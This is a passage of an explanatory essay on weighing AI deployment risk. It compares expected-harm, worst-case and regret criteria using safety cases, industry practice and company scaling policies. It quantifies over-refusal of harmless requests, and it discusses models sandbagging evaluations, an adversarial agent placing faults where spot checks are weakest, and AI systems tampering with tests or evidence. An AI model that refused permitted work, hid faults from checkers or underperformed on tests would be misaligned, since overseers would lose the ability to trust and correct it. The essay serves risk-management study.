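FORTRESS also includes harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, so it can detect models that refuse too much. Claude Fable 5 has the best score of the nine models on the harmful requests, 96.0%, but scores only 55.1% on the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 82.4% and 98.1% respectively. An overseer who cares only about the most harmful answers would prefer Fable 5, while one who also counts the benefit lost to refusals has to weigh Fable 5's 13.6-point lead on harmful requests against Sol's 43-point lead on harmless ones.

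Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and both models behave as they did in the test. Fable 5 then has the lower expected loss only if answering a harmful request is more than about 3,200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. But most harmless requests are very different from those in FORTRESS. If only one in a hundred is similar, and both models answer the rest, the threshold falls to about 32. Using the stress-test score as the refusal rate for ordinary use would then overstate the expected loss from Fable 5's refusals of harmless requests by a factor of 100.

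### Dividing a checking budget

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to check an agent's work on internal tools and payment code. The internal tools have a 40% chance of a serious fault, which would cause a loss of 20. The payment code has a 1% chance of one, which would cause a loss of 200. Each 10 hours spent checking either halves the chance of missing a fault there.

Without any checking, the expected losses are 8 for internal tools and 2 for payments. The best division under expected harm is 30 hours on the tools and 10 on payments, which reduces each expected loss to 1. The worst-case criterion does not use the 40% and 1% fault probabilities, and divides the hours so that a fault would cause the same average loss in either place. Minimax regret compares each outcome with that of putting all 40 hours where the fault turned out to be, and divides the hours so that the shortfall is the same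 in either case.

| Criterion | Hours on internal tools | Hours on payments | Expected loss | Largest average loss from a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 30 | 10 | **2.0** | 100 |
| Worst case | 3.4 | 36.6 | 6.5 | **15.8** |
| Minimax regret | 8.4 | 31.6 | 4.7 | 22.4 |

Dividing the hours by expected harm is reasonable for ordinary bugs. An adversarial agent that knew the division would put a fault in the payment code, where the average loss would be 100. If the team thinks this likely, it should raise the 1%. At 10%, the expected-harm division becomes about 13 hours on the tools and 27 on payments. Choosing at random which changes to read, as in the inspection games, would also make it harder for the agent to hide a fault.

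The gpt-oss study involved a similar decision. OpenAI spent its fine-tuning effort on its own model and lacked the capacity to do the same for every rival. That was the right choice for estimating the worst case for gpt-oss, but OpenAI might have learned more about how much risk the release added by also fine-tuning at least one rival model.

An expected loss of 2.0 comes with a possible loss of 100 in the payment code, which a manager can overlook when comparing 2.0 with 6.5. The worst-case division gives payments nine tenths of the hours because the possible loss there is so large. A manager could misread this as a sign that the payment code is probably faulty, when the chance of a fault is still 1%.

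### What a safety case should claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim is the conclusion that a decision-maker will act on, and each criterion requires a different one:

- Worst case: in this deployment, the system can't cause a loss above a stated limit in any of the listed states.
- Expected harm: the expected loss over a stated period is below a limit.
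- Regret: no available alternative would do better by more than a stated amount in any of the listed states.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Google DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. The main claim was a worst-case one, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the abstract Google DeepMind made a claim about probability, calling the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

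Stephen Barrett led a six-person external review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers praised the case's clear argument and its openness about possible objections. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in a deployment decision or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They developed three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify the claim.

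The counter-case on human oversight depends most on the criterion. Google DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

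One such example is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen. To estimate expected harm, the reviewers would also need to know how often an approved change goes this badly wrong. The Knight Capital loss is also below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. Both events were accidents, so they count more against the broad claim in the case than against a narrower one about harm through scheming.

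The case against the evaluations depends only partly on the criterion. Gemini might have deliberately done badly on the tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If nobody can rule that out, the worst-case claim fails, while an overseer using expected harm would give the test results less weight. The reviewers treat any one of their six objections as sufficient if it is strong enough, which is an appropriate way to judge a claim that something can't happen.

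Other objections to the evaluations apply under any criterion. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were versions of one task, in which the model has to notice that it can't succeed without changing a configuration file, so eleven failures are much weaker evidence than they seem. The reviewers also say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion trials without a failure. The case would therefore still fail if the claim were restated as a probability, unless the overseer accepted a much higher probability of failure.

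The remaining objection is that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Developers update models after testing them, a model could tamper with the test software, and commercial pressure could weaken oversight. This objection applies under any criterion, because any estimate of loss has to describe the system people actually use.

The case doesn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these definitions, an overseer can't fill in the losses or list the states.

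Google DeepMind could have used "almost certainly incapable" as its top claim, which a single counterexample would not have refuted. But that claim would have needed a probability, and the reviewers found no figure for the remaining risk. They didn't supply one either, because they thought the necessary likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped too much. None of the counter-cases compares deployment with an alternative, such as giving the model less access. A deployment could fail the worst-case claim and still have the smallest regret of the available options.

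These distinctions will matter more if other companies build on such safety cases. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They note that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the AI component, which frontier developers don't currently provide. If the robotics company relied on Google DeepMind's top claim, it would have a worst-case statement about a different deployment, under Google's oversight, but no probability of harm to use in estimating the risk from its own robots.

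## How regulated industries and AI safety rules combine the criteria

The robotics company in that example would get a worst-case claim but no probability. The operator of a nuclear power station normally has to work out both, using two kinds of safety analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares how five industries combine these analyses and argues that AI developers should combine them too. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

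In *deterministic safety analysis*, engineers check whether a design survives every accident on a fixed list, under pessimistic assumptions. *Probabilistic safety analysis*, another name for the probabilistic risk assessment described earlier, covers as many accident sequences as possible and uses realistic assumptions. For a list *D* of accidents, the two tests are roughly:

- deterministic: *L*(*a*, *s*) ≤ limit for every *s* in *D*
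- probabilistic: Σₛ π(*s*) · *L*(*a*, *s*) ≤ limit

The deterministic test applies Wald's worst-case rule with a pass/fail threshold. It doesn't rank the designs that pass, so a regulator can use another criterion to choose between them. The probabilistic test is closer to the expected-harm criterion, but regulators often limit the frequency of one bad outcome instead of the total expected loss, which makes the test a chance constraint.

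### Two tests for one reactor

Nuclear regulators list the accidents that a reactor design must withstand, called *design basis accidents*. One is the sudden loss of coolant through a broken pipe. Engineers assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and they may also assume that the operators respond late. They must then show that the emergency cooling still prevents damage to the core. The design passes or fails regardless of how probable a broken pipe is.

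For the probabilistic analysis, engineers draw an *event tree* of what could follow an initial fault. They use *fault trees* to work backwards from the failure of a safety system to the combinations of broken parts that would cause it. The analysis has three levels, which these invented figures illustrate:

1. The first level estimates how often the core is damaged. If a small leak happens once in 100 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, this sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years.
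2. The second estimates how often radioactive material escapes. If the containment building fails in one of ten such cases, that is once in a million years.
3. The third estimates the harm to people and the environment outside the plant. If a release kills 500 people, this sequence adds 0.0005 expected deaths a year.

A full probabilistic analysis adds up the risk from thousands of accident sequences. The methods date from the Reactor Safety Study, but they became much more influential after Three Mile Island, because that kind of combination of equipment failures and human errors had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis. Regulators kept the list of accidents used in deterministic analysis and used the probabilistic results to find combinations that weren't on it.

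From the late 1990s, the aviation industry added safety management systems to its fixed design rules, because complying with the rules had not prevented accidents that involved people, procedures and technology together. Airlines and manufacturers now rate hazards on a matrix of likelihood and severity. But an aircraft must still be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

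*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. The UK nuclear rules therefore combine a hard limit on the highest risks with a comparison of costs and benefits for risks in the middle range.

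The code-review team could combine the tests in a similar way. Suppose it includes the adversarial agent in its list of states, rejects any scheme that could lose more than 75 in a listed state, and picks the remaining scheme with the smallest expected loss. Spot checks fail because they could lose 100. Full review and refusal pass, and the team chooses full review because its expected loss is smaller. Unlike the chance constraint discussed earlier, this limit excludes spot checks however unlikely an adversary is.

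### What five industries do

| Industry | Fixed tests | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Survive the listed accidents | Frequency of core damage and release, and harm outside the plant |
| Civil aviation | Climb after an engine failure at take-off | Matrix of likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Stress tests against a severe recession or market fall | Chance and size of large losses |
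| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The balance between worst-case and probabilistic criteria varies a good deal across industries. The US Navy doesn't use probabilistic assessments to certify submarines, because nobody can verify the assessments. Banks rely mainly on probabilities. One common measure, *value at risk*, is the loss a bank expects not to exceed on, say, 95% of days. It doesn't show how large losses could be on the other 5%, so banks also calculate the average loss on those days, called *conditional value at risk*.

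The two measures rank the schemes in the code-review example differently. The 95% value at risk is 10 for spot checks and 18 for full review, so spot checks look better. For either scheme, the worst 5% of cases are the 1% with an adversarial agent and another 4% with a careless one. The conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in those cases, is 28 for spot checks and 26.4 for full review, so full review looks slightly better. Conditional value at risk is another way to give bad cases extra weight, but calculating it still requires the 1% probability of an adversarial agent.

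Touzet and colleagues conclude that all five industries they reviewed use some deterministic elements to rule out unacceptable events. Their evidence is weakest for cybersecurity. The usual severity score measures how serious a weakness is, mostly without accounting for how likely anyone is to exploit it, and neither a high nor a low score establishes whether a system will survive an attack. This matters because cybersecurity is the industry whose opponents adapt to its defences, which makes it the closest of the five to overseeing an adversarial AI system.

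They also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof that these harms can't occur. None of the five industries meets this standard, because a fixed test covers only the accidents on its list.

### Why AI has few hard guarantees

An engineer can predict how a reactor's cooling system will respond to a broken pipe because people designed its parts and know the physics. AI developers train a model instead of designing its parts, so they have no comparable design from which to predict its behavior. Touzet and colleagues give three further reasons why the nuclear approach doesn't transfer directly to AI. A general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can write a complete and stable list of credible accidents. Models can find ways around the rules meant to contain them. And developers can't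 directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system, or say with confidence which measurements would predict them.

Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend more research on provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, fixed tests are easier to apply to the safeguards around a model than to the model itself. A team can check whether an agent in an offline datacentre could reach the internet if one lock or firewall failed, without understanding how the agent works. But like resetting the datacentre, this check does nothing about errors in the research that the agent sends out.

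### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide not to release a model if doing so would raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* refers only to what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw without help. When Koessler and colleagues made their proposal in 2024, AI companies were adopting capability thresholds but had no clear risk thresholds.

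Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because capability is only a proxy for risk. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds. Companies would average over uncertain outcomes when writing the rule, then apply the simpler capability test to each model.

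European rules have a similar structure. As a first filter, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in 2025, developers also have to model these risks and decide whether they are acceptable. They normally do this by defining tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and they may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, which is a pessimistic assumption. The code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so two developers could follow it and accept quite different risks.

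Early company frameworks also mixed the criteria. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company deploy a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It based the ratings on the "worst known case", a version of the model specially adapted to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used early warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reached a critical capability.

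### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, linked capability levels to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

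The policy has four capability thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model can reach another, for automated research, by doubling the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power would grow ninefold each year without AI's help, doubling the pace would mean it grows 81-fold.

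At each threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety. Some of these arguments concern probabilities, such as the claim that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but the policy doesn't quantify "significantly". Others start from pessimistic assumptions. Once a model can automate research, the developer should show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The developer should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence.

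Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, which is an expected-harm question. If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may also argue that its own models add little to a risk that others would impose anyway. OpenAI made the same kind of marginal comparison for gpt-oss, and Anthropic's argument resembles regret for the same reason. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument.

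The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy makes the loss from refusal depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world could be less safe. That may be right, but every developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. The policy keeps a stricter rule for when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

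Anthropic applies the policy in its risk reports. The August 2026 report covers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, much like a list of design basis accidents. Anthropic claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and, separately, that its threat modelling is sufficient. The second claim concerns whether the list is complete, which no test of the listed pathways can establish. The report gives its overall ratings in words. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", while the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for the best tests.

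Such a rating also depends on the safeguards being in place. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for those chats over about eleven months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. A nuclear engineer would have assumed from the start that one important safeguard had failed and checked whether the others were enough. Anthropic could do the same for its filters without estimating how likely an outage is.

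### How much confidence a framework implies

Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) that AI developers' safety frameworks address only the dangers the developers have identified. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had at the time. None stated how much risk the company would accept after safeguards, or described a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

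They find the same problem in Google DeepMind's wording. Where it referred to models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose", because a test can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has such a capability, and the test detects it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (0.02 ÷ 0.82). A developer who records the model simply as below the threshold treats that chance as zero.

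Anthropic's policy at the time also promised a compelling case that the company had left out no substantial risk, even though the company said it didn't yet understand the risks of highly persuasive AI well enough to include them in its commitments. Collman and colleagues argue that not understanding a risk is no reason to omit it. They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their tests and safeguards, and the risk they are willing to accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They expect honest figures to show that the companies should stop.

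The best reply comes from Koessler and colleagues' earlier reasons for caution about risk thresholds. If approval depends on an estimate that nobody can check, a developer has an incentive to produce a low one. A capability test is easier for others to repeat. Crossing its threshold can trigger safeguards without agreement on the probability of disaster, and a model that stays below it need not be considered safe.

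This is a good reason not to let an estimate decide alone, but companies should still publish one. Koessler and colleagues themselves wanted companies to set risk thresholds and use them to choose the capability thresholds. Without that step, an outsider can't tell whether a capability threshold corresponds to a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe. Anthropic has since partly addressed the criticism by assessing overall risk and weighing it against benefits, though still in words instead of numbers.

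### A principle or a compromise

One could defend this mix on the principle that fixed tests should apply where probabilities are unreliable or the damage is irreversible, and averages everywhere else. The Navy's refusal to certify submarines on probabilities fits this principle. So does the banks' heavy use of probabilities, since banks have plenty of data on ordinary losses. The aviation rule fits less well, because engineers know fairly accurately how often engines fail, yet regulators still require the aircraft to survive a failure. The rule more likely exists because designers can meet it at a tolerable cost.

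The fixed test also depends on probabilities, since regulators list only *credible* accidents. A hard limit also violates Savage's axioms, because it excludes a scheme that could lose 76 and accepts one that could lose 74, regardless of their other merits. Combining the criteria is therefore a compromise, and each industry's accidents have strongly shaped its details.

Combining the two tests is still a sensible compromise, because they tend to fail for different reasons. A wrong probability doesn't affect the fixed test, and an incomplete list does less damage if a broader search looks for what it omits. Suppose each test wrongly passes 10% of unsafe designs. If their errors are independent, only 1% of unsafe designs pass both. If both tests rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that a model behaves normally when it recognises an evaluation, 10% could still pass both. Adding a second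 test also means rejecting more safe designs. If each test wrongly rejects 10% of safe designs, again independently, 19% of safe designs fail at least one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists risk acceptance and deployment decisions among the areas with unresolved problems. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement about a risk report, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator. Outside reviewers may also depend on the developer. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it asked for no redactions.

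### When the two tests disagree

If a scheme has a low expected loss but fails a fixed test, the analyst should first look for a change that would let it pass. With the limit of 75, spot checks fail because an adversarial agent could cause a loss of 100. The verified sandbox from earlier would halve that loss to 50, so spot checks would pass. Their expected loss would be about 3.2, still the lowest of the three schemes (leaving out the cost of the sandbox). If no such change exists, the analyst could ask whether the listed accident is credible, but should ask this about every scheme, because removing an accident from the list when a favoured scheme fails would make the test pointless.

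When a design survives every listed accident but its estimated risk is still too high, the list is usually missing something. The analyst can find the accident sequences that contribute most to the estimate and add them to the list, as nuclear engineers learned to do after Three Mile Island. If the estimate depends mostly on one very uncertain number, it is worth trying to get a more accurate value for that number before redesigning anything.

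In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. It disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, so both judgements can be right, and the low estimate is no reason to ignore the threshold.

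The next step depends on the loss a false alarm would cause. Suppose the safeguards attached to a threshold impose a loss of 1 unit and would prevent an expected loss of 10 if the model has crossed it. They are worth having if the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%, so "plausible" could well be enough. If the only response were to withdraw the model, at a loss of 50, preventing the same expected loss of 10 would not justify it even if the model had certainly crossed.

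In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have called for, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".
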